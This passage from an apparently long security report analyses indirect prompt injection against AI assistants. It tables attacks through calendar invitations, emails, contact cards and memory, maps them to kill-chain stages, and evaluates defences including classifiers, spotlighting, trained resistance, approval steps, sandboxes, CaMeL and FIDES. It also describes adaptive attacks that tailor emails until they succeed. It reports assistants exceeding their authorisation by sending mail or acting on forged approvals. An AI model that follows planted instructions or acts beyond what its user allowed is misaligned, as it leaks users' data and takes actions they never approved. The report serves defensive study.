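| ZombieAgent with memory | File | 3, later close to 2 | Read connected accounts, store memories, open web pages | A check on what entered memory | Data theft in later chats |
| Miggo's attack on Gemini | Invitation | 3 | Read and create events | Approval of the new event | Private meetings copied to the attacker |
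| Gemini and the smart home | Invitation | 3 | Read events, control devices | Approval of device control | Windows opened, boiler turned on |
| Comet and 1Password | Invitation | 3 | Act on any site where the user is signed in | A block on the vault's website | Takeover of the password account |
| OpenClaw and the false team lead | Email | Apparently 1 | Read mail, send replies | A check of the sender's address | Passwords sent out |
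| Claude Desktop | Calendar event | 3 | Read events, run commands | Confirmation prompts | Code execution |
| OpenClaw contact card | Contact card | 3 | Run commands | Isolation from the computer | Code execution |
| OpenClaw mail hook | Email | 1 | Receive mail automatically, write to the plugin folder | A sandbox, or approval of plugins | Code execution |

Attacks through the same entry point can have very different outcomes. Text in a calendar led to a leaked schedule, an open window, a stolen password account and a running program. Emails led to anything from a false alert to control of the computer.

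The grade is no better a predictor of the outcome, since Grade 3 attacks produced every kind of outcome in the table. The grade affects how easily the user can avoid an attack, but the permissions determine how much the attacker can then do.

The table cannot show how common each combination of permissions is. Researchers chose these products and often connected the accounts and tools themselves.

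In most of these attacks, the assistant used access that the user had granted. OpenAI says in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system, but does not establish which actions the agent has authority to take. Chu argues that harm from agents comes from combining authorised actions rather than from any single one. The Claude attack, which used two connectors, is an example.

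### One invitation, six assistants

Suppose a stranger's invitation appears on a project manager's calendar. That afternoon she asks her assistant what she has on this week, and it reads the invitation and follows the instructions planted in it. The next table applies this scenario to six assistants. Each can do everything the assistants above it can, plus one more thing.

| What the assistant can do | Worst outcome |
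|---|---|
| Read her calendar and answer in plain text, without links or images | She gets a false answer. She might miss a client meeting, or phone a fraudster whose number appears as the organiser's. |
| Also read her mail and files | The false answer is more convincing, because it can mention her real projects and colleagues. No data leaves unless she passes it on. |
| Also display images from any website | The attacker receives whatever the assistant can find in her calendar, mail and files. |
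| Also change events and send email without asking | The assistant cancels her meetings and sends phishing emails to her contacts from her own address. |
| Also control a browser in which she is signed in to her accounts | The attacker takes over some of those accounts, or orders goods at her expense. |
| Also run commands on her computer with her rights | The attacker's program controls everything her account on the computer can reach, and can keep running after she closes the assistant. |

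If an assistant can read a user's mail and files but has no way to send data out, the worst outcome is a false answer. Letting it display images seems minor compared with giving it access to years of correspondence, but it can allow an attacker to steal what the assistant reads, because loading an image can send data to an outside server. The amount at risk then depends on how much the assistant can read.

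An assistant does not have to get these abilities in this order. One that could only read invitations and run commands would go straight from the first row to the last. Keeping it out of her mailbox would barely help, because the attacker's program could search the computer for her mail itself.

An approval step makes the worst outcome less severe in some rows but not in others. If the fourth assistant had to get her approval for each email and calendar change, the worst action would be one she approved by mistake. Images would still load without her approval, so the theft in the third row would remain possible. Similarly, a working sandbox around the sixth assistant's commands would protect her computer but not the accounts open in her browser.

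The trifecta and the Rule of Two both separate the first two assistants from the last four. The last four have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and they also have Meta's properties A, B and C. Either rule is therefore a useful warning for a developer about to add image display to a mail assistant. The rules are less help to an employer choosing between an assistant that can send email and one that can run commands, because both assistants fail both rules.

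### How many stages documented attacks reached

*The Promptware Kill Chain* measures attacks differently, by the number of steps they go through. Security specialists use "kill chain" for the sequence of stages in an intrusion. Brodt and his co-authors apply the idea to what they call promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malicious software. Their chain has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
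2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's instructions.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model find out which data and tools are available.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond a single response.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the assistant new instructions while the attack is under way.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, apps or people.
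7. Action on objective: the attacker gets the final result, such as stolen data.

An attack can skip stages. For example, it does not need to overcome safety training if the attacker plants only requests that the model would carry out anyway.

The analysis covered 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, involving coding assistants and chatbots as well as assistants that read mail.

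| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No attack reached more than five stages. The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages. The abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen", while the table and the case-by-case entries each add up to 22. The introduction probably uses a partial count, since 15 matches the total for the last period alone.

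In the table, the share of attacks with at least four stages rose from zero in 2023 to 58% in 2024 and 71% after that. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because the table has only three cases from 2023 and its attacks were chosen for prominence rather than sampled from all known ones. Nassi also worked on the research behind three of the nine attacks with five stages, including Morris II and the planted invitations for Gemini.

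The count of stages is also generous in places. One of EchoLeak's four stages is persistence, because the email stayed in the mailbox, where a later question could retrieve it. By that standard, almost any email the user doesn't delete persists. GeminiJack's entry under privilege escalation is "Zero-click RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for the search step), which describes how the text reached the model, not a gain in privileges. A stricter count would give both attacks fewer stages.

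More stages do not mean a worse result. Of the five attacks the paper lists as ending in remote code execution, two took three stages and three took four. None of the nine five-stage attacks is listed as ending in code execution. Most of them ended in stolen data, and the others include a worm and the Gemini attacks on smart homes and phone cameras.

Code execution probably needs fewer stages because the attacker can stop using the assistant once a program is running. In attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on Devin, an AI software engineer, ordinary malware then maintained the attacker's control. Only two of the 36 attacks, one on ChatGPT and one on Microsoft Copilot, kept sending instructions through the language model. According to the paper, code execution can also start a separate, conventional kill chain, which its count leaves out.

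The number of stages is a better indicator than the four conditions of how long an attack lasts and how far it spreads. ZombieAgent and EchoLeak both stole data, so the four conditions put them in the same class. ZombieAgent reached five stages because it could remain in ChatGPT's memory and send itself to other people. This requires the assistant to have two extra permissions, one to store memories and one to contact other people or reveal their addresses.

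### Cases that strain the conditions

Until Cato published its findings, anyone who assessed Copilot's code sandbox from Microsoft's documentation would have concluded that running code gave Copilot no additional way to send data out. One of the attacks in Simonovich's report used the sandbox to send data out. The condition for theft was correct, but an outsider relying on the documentation would have misapplied it.

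The sandbox partly worked. Nothing in the accounts of ReLeak suggests that the code reached the employee's own computer, which may be why the outcome was theft and not a takeover. Isolation therefore needs at least two separate judgements, one about the network and one about the user's files, because a single "yes" for "runs in a sandbox" doesn't show which of them the code can reach.

In other cases, the assistant lacked a permission itself but could use it through another app or agent. Gemini used Zoom's access to the camera, and Atlas used the ability of Amazon's shopping assistant to make purchases. Applying the conditions correctly therefore requires counting the permissions of every app and agent that the assistant can start or instruct. The user's own list of connectors may show only a small part of these permissions.

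Memory is a particular problem for Meta's rule because the rule counts properties within one session. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, the text the model receives as input. If the assistant loads stored memories into that window, text from a stranger's file can reappear in a chat that seems to involve only the user's own data. Chu warns that an attacker can plant such text weeks before it takes effect. An assistant that has ever saved something from an outside source should therefore count as exposed to untrusted text in later sessions too.

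Permission to store memories is also permission to change something, though it may not look like it. An assessor using the trifecta would not have flagged Radware's attack on a user's stored medical history, because the attack did not need to send any data out. The attack does meet the condition for unauthorised action if the assessor counts memory as something the assistant can write to.

"Private data" also includes what the user types into the conversation. The Grok attack could take the user's prompts, so an assistant with no connected mailbox may still have something worth stealing, such as the user's symptoms or salary.

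The conditions rank what an attacker can do without the victim's help, which is different from what the victim loses. An attacker who runs a program on a spare laptop may get nothing of value. But an assistant that can only write text could still cause a company to lose its next payment to a supplier, if a false summary leads an employee to change the supplier's bank details. In that case, the permission that matters is the employee's permission to change those details.

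## Defences and how much they have been shown to stop

An attacker's text does harm only if it reaches the model and the model follows it. Filters, labels on untrusted text and model training are meant to prevent this. Approval steps, blocks on outgoing data and sandboxes limit the damage when an attack gets through. Researchers can test a filter or a model by counting how many attacks succeed, but most of the evidence on outgoing-data blocks and sandboxes consists of past bypasses and their fixes.

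A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had and whether they could revise the attack after a failure. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, a person or another model keeps rewriting the attack until it works or the tries run out. Several defences that looked excellent in static tests have done poorly in adaptive ones.

### Removing hidden content

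Before a connector passes an email to the model, it can delete whatever the recipient would not see, such as code comments, white or zero-size letters and zero-width characters. This needs no language model and has almost no downside for the user, although a crude rule can damage legitimate text, such as flag emojis that contain invisible characters.

Deleting invisible text would have stopped the version of the attack that 0DIN used against Gemini's email summaries. It would not have affected LayerX's attack on Claude Desktop or Varonis's emails to OpenClaw, because neither used hidden text.

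The connector has to delete this text before it extracts the plain words, because extraction removes the formatting that shows which words were hidden.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually small, model that scores incoming text for signs of an injection. The assistant rejects anything that scores above a threshold. The main drawback is false alarms. If a company receives 100,000 outside emails a day, ten of them hostile, and its classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 1,000 harmless emails to catch at most ten hostile ones. Raising the threshold would let more harmless emails through, but also more attacks.

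Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested a kind of email that such filters may be badly suited to catch. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails addressed to someone whose assistant could send mail. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made an ordinary request. Neither version used the stock phrases of prompt injections.

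Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, scored all 8,400 emails. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen email claiming authority would score higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. It was 0.43 for one version and 0.59 for the other, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A classifier trained to recognise claims of authority might do better on this test, because the two versions differ by a visible clause. But it could not determine from the email alone whether a claim was true, since that depends on what the user has authorised.

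### Marking content as untrusted

Developers can also leave the text in place and tell the model not to trust it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes the simplest version, delimiting, in which the software puts separators around retrieved text and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. This adds a few words to each request.

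Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tried stronger markings in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), such as inserting a special character between all the words of the untrusted text. They reported that, in static tests, the attack success rate fell from above 50% to below 2%, with little effect on how well the model did its tasks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, against adaptive attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

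Marking untrusted content is still worthwhile because it stops the easiest attacks with almost no overhead. OpenClaw's developers responded to Imperva's contact-card attack by moving the card's fields into a channel for untrusted information. But labelling the fields as untrusted doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them that way.

### Training the model to resist

A company can train the model itself to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, was trained on pairs of answers to favour the one that ignored a planted instruction over the one that followed it.

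According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play to help the company find and fix weaknesses before release. One reason was that its newest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show improvement.

Training can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested their paired emails on SecAlign and the Llama model it is based on. In half the tests, the user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In the other half, the user had authorised a reply.

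| Share of cases in which the model sent an email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply authorised, either email | 97% to 98% | Over 99% |

The model with the extra safety training exceeded its instructions more often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest it had learned to resist the usual phrasing of injections rather than to check what the user had allowed. The claim of authority added only three or four percentage points, so most failures were not responses to deception.

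The researchers also tested both models on 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Neither model sent anything. The user had asked the models to flag suspicious content. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%, so a model that has learned to ignore hostile text may also fail to mention it.

SecAlign is a research model, and these results don't show that the training of ChatGPT or Claude has the same side effects.

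### Results for the newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic report injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays an analysis by the blog CellCog that puts resistance to indirect injection at 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Sol's resistance to direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, was 99.99%.

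Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November. The October figures therefore describe OpenAI's previous generation of models.

*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, allows a comparison across companies and is recent enough to include Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from an existing benchmark and added hostile text modelled on attacks it had studied. An attack counted as successful if it achieved its aim, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

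| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

The margins of error overlap for neighbouring models, so the exact order of the first four is uncertain, but the gap between them and many other models is clear. DeepSeek's V4 Pro failed in 51.4% of cases, and Grok 4.5, the predecessor of the Grok model in the table, failed in 91.4%. Connecting a cheaper or older model to a mailbox may therefore carry several times the risk.

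PromptArmor advertises the high success rates of its attacks and has a commercial interest in them. Its tasks are also longer and more complicated than summarising an inbox.

Results for one model vary greatly from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, shows how much.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | About 0% |
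| Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| OpenAI's indirect tests, August 2026 | 3.77% |
| Harder attacks through search results and function calls | About 9% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 33.3% |

The connector and function-call figures come from OpenAI's own scores of 1.000 and 0.910, as quoted by the security vendor NeuralTrust. A buyer who saw only the connector score might think the problem was solved. The GPT-Red and August figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure success in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

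If OpenAI's August and October tests are comparable, Sol improved between the two generations, from 3.77% to 2.87%, while Luna got worse, from 2.94% to 4.20%.

Anthropic's models show a similar spread. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. On PromptArmor's tasks, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 10.0%, the same as for the newer Fable 5.2.

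No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is a good result but does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

Coding agents also did better in adaptive tests during 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports from Anthropic's June system card that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, reports further improvement against indirect injection but gives no figures. It adds that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at handling claims of authorisation it could not verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails exploited the same weakness.

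### Repeated tries

A low rate per message can still add up to a high risk over time. If each hostile message has an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability that at least one of n messages succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 1% per message, 100 messages give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per message | 10 messages | 100 messages | 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
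| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If a model improvement makes each hostile message ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker can restore the original overall risk by sending about ten times as many emails, which takes little effort.

PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which probably means five tries per case. If Fable 5.2's 10.0% is the share of cases in which at least one of five independent tries worked, the formula gives a success rate of about 2.1% per try. If 10.0% is the average for a single try, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed about 41% of the time.

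The outcomes of real messages are rarely independent. An email that has failed once against a model will usually fail again, so sending 100 copies gives an attacker much less than a 63% chance of success. As the attacks arrived, Irarrázaval's assistant also became more likely to treat messages as suspicious. The formula therefore overstates the risk from a clumsy attacker.

Tests with fixed emails overstate how well an assistant resists an attacker who learns from each failure. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 150 of their email scenarios, in which the user had not authorised the assistant to send anything. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the emails to attack an assistant running on the same model. The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions and three independent runs of up to 15 tries each, and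 it succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

If each try had a 0.67% chance of success, at least one of 45 independent tries would succeed about 26% of the time, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the gain. Most of it came from tailoring the message to that assistant and its instructions, since the attacker's opening email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

The most effective attack emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, succeeding in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore prepare an email on one system and send the victim only the finished version. The models tested are all older, so these percentages don't show how often the emails would succeed against Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

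An attacker with no particular target can spread attempts across many people. If 10,000 assistants read an email with a 1% chance of success, about 100 will follow its instructions, and each victim will have received only one hostile message.

### Parsing tool results

Assistants often receive far more text than they need. To send an email, an assistant needs one address, but a contacts tool may also return a postal address, a job description and comments that an outsider wrote. Yu and colleagues try to give the assistant only the text the task requires.

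One defence uses software that prompts a language model, before the assistant calls a tool, to specify the expected data, its format and a plausible range of values. For example, a date must be in a date format, and an age must fall within a human lifespan. After the tool runs, a model extracts the data that meets these requirements, and the software discards the rest, such as a planted paragraph where an email address was expected.

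This does not work when the user wants a whole email summarised, because the email is the data. In such cases, the software gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call another tool. If it does, the software treats the text as hostile and either rejects it or has the model remove the passage responsible.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, using three openly available models. The two best combinations of these steps kept the average success rate below 1%. Yu and colleagues also calculate

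risk = attack success rate / share of user tasks completed under attack,

so that a defence cannot look good merely by making the assistant useless. Their combinations produced 0.2 to 1 successful attacks for every 100 completed tasks. The best alternative, which limits the assistant in advance to the tools a task needs, allowed three to six.

With the defence in place, the assistant completed a moderate share of users' tasks, though not the highest, and every tool call needs extra processing by a language model. The tests covered only three fixed types of attack, and no attacker revised a message to fool the extraction step, which is itself a language model reading hostile text.

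Data can be false even when its format is correct, such as a fraudster's bank account number given in place of the real one. The check on whole emails also misses false summaries, because a planted security alert can mislead the user without making the model call a tool.

### Approval steps and approval fatigue

An approval step protects users only if the assistant asks for approval and they notice what is wrong with the request. In some products, the model decides when to ask. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a summary that Tabbit marks as unverified, gives GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 0.98 for asking before financial actions, 0.99 for other high-risk actions and 0.93 for general actions.

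The rate of harm after an approval step is roughly

f × (m + (1 − m) × a),

where f is the share of hostile messages the model follows, m is the share of actions for which it fails to ask, and a is the share of harmful requests the user approves. Suppose f is 3% and m is 7%, in line with the general score. If the user approves half of the harmful requests, the rate falls from 3% to only 1.6%. If she approves one in 20, it falls to about 0.35%. This calculation assumes that hostile text does not also persuade the model to skip the question. Software that stops every call to a chosen tool avoids that problem.

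People who see dozens of harmless approval requests a day stop reading them, which makes them more likely to approve a harmful one that looks much the same. OpenClaw acknowledges that after a few minutes users let the agent run without asking, and OpenAI keeps its link warnings rare to avoid this approval fatigue. These are companies' reports about their own users, not controlled measurements of how often people approve an attack.

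Asking users for approval less often may therefore protect them better, provided another safeguard covers the routine actions. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing its coding agent, Claude Code, cut approval requests by 84% in the company's own use. Claude Code also has an Auto Mode, which replaces many of these requests with an automatic check. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who says that Opus 5's training, injection detectors and Auto Mode together reduce successful attacks to "~0". That figure is for a coding agent and comes from the company that makes it.

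A user can also state in advance what needs her approval. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's email asked the assistant to carry out a task it was authorised to do and to write to an outside contact, which it was not authorised to do. Without a stated limit, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said in one sentence that outside messages required her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two, and the assistants still completed the permitted task. The experiment had no attacker, so it does not show that the limit would hold against someone trying to get around it.

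### Blocked exits, sandboxes and restricted modes

Software can refuse to load an image or open an address regardless of the model's output. Users then see some broken images and extra warnings, and the assistant cannot open some pages. Vendors have closed most of the routes for leaking data that researchers reported, but ZombieAgent and ReLeak found others that the fixes had left open.

Sandboxes have a similar record. OpenAI gave the ChatGPT agent it launched in July 2025 a command line with limited network access, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The agent can analyse data without access to the user's computer, but programs that need the user's local files or arbitrary websites will not work. Microsoft cut Copilot's sandbox off from the network entirely, but Cato's researchers still got data out of it.

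The software between the model and its tools can also have flaws. Cross describes two in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents, which Microsoft disclosed in May 2026. They let injected text run code by manipulating how the framework matched the model's output to tools, so a more resistant model would have only partly fixed the problem.

Restricted modes, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and OpenClaw's separate mail reader, turn off several risky abilities at once. OpenAI's Atlas browser also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's signed-in accounts. Each mode removes one of the properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

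Users lose the features that made the assistant attractive, and they have to know that these modes exist. These limits can also have gaps, as Check Point found in Lockdown Mode and Zenity found in Perplexity's block on local files. No published success rate shows how much safer these modes make users.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 track where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide what the assistant may do with it. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described one of them, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a project manager asks her assistant to send the agenda to the client named in Monday's meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

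1. A language model that sees only her request writes a short program: find the notes, extract the client's address, fetch the agenda, send it. It never reads the notes.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the notes to a second model that has no tools and can only return data in a fixed form.
3. The software attaches a record to every value, showing its source and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
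4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against written rules. One rule might allow the agenda to go only to people who already have access to it. If the call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

Text planted in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never saw that text. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address, which the rule in the last step is meant to catch.

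CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It needed nearly three times as many tokens for a typical task. Somebody also has to write the rules, and asking the user frequent questions would bring back approval fatigue. CaMeL suits requests in which the user's words determine the steps. It has trouble with a request to do whatever the client's latest email asks, because the steps then depend on the email.

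FIDES, from Microsoft, appeared in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and lets the model plan as it goes. The software labels each item as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When two items, x and y, combine, the result is trusted only if both were, and

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

meaning that only people who may read both items may read the result. If the finance team and the project manager may read a budget, and the client and the project manager may read an email, only the project manager may read a summary of the two.

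When a tool returns a stranger's email, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether the sender agrees to meet on Thursday. If the planning model needs to read the whole email, FIDES reveals it but marks everything the model does afterwards as influenced by untrusted text. FIDES can then block important actions, such as payments, or block data from being sent to someone not permitted to read it.

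FIDES completed a broad range of AgentDojo tasks under these rules. Its guarantees, like CaMeL's, hold even if the model fails to recognise an attack, so an adaptive attacker gains much less from better wording. However, they require correct labels and rules that cover the harmful action. For example, if a company labels its shared drive as trusted, that label also covers a paragraph that an outsider added to a shared document.

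Both designs protect actions and the movement of data, but they don't ensure that the assistant's answers are accurate. A summary of a misleading email may still be misleading.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for an agent that works with other people. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The mention of approval is not an instruction, but the agent should act on it if it is true. An attacker can exploit this by falsely claiming approval. A design that never lets outside text influence actions would ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

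Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same factors to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by misrepresenting one of them, such as who sent the request or who authorised it.

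The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent after it has made every check available to it. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has produced the same evidence and the action is wrong. Because the agent sees the same thing, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − p and wrongly acts in the hostile case with probability p, so

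(1 − p) + p = 1.

Reducing one kind of error increases the other by the same amount. An agent that acts on such requests 20% of the time stops 80% of the attacks but also refuses 80% of the honest requests.

The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends largely on the assumption that two such situations exist. The authors acknowledge that the theorem does not establish that they always will, so the paper's title overstates the result. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify. If it can look up the refund in the company's approval system, the honest and forged emails no longer look the same. The authors expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible but unproven.

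Their experiments suggest that agents also make mistakes when they have better information. In 300 scenarios, a user authorised an agent to handle certain requests from another person, who then asked for something outside that permission. With no history of earlier requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 30% to 36% of cases. After up to ten legitimate requests from the same person, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for the other two. An attacker could exploit this reliance on past requests by behaving well at first to shape what the agent treats as normal.

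A limit outside the model doesn't depend on detecting whether the email is honest. For example, a company can require a second person to approve every payment to a new account. Even an agent fully deceived by a forged approval then can't send the money on its own. The theorem still applies, because the rule also delays honest payments. But the company can choose which actions to delay, and limit the rule to the few that would be hard to undo.

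Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian largely accept this. They write that their argument does not make defences futile, and they recommend having the model reason about context while separate software checks claims against reliable records. A simple example is the staff-directory lookup that would have caught Varonis's false team lead.
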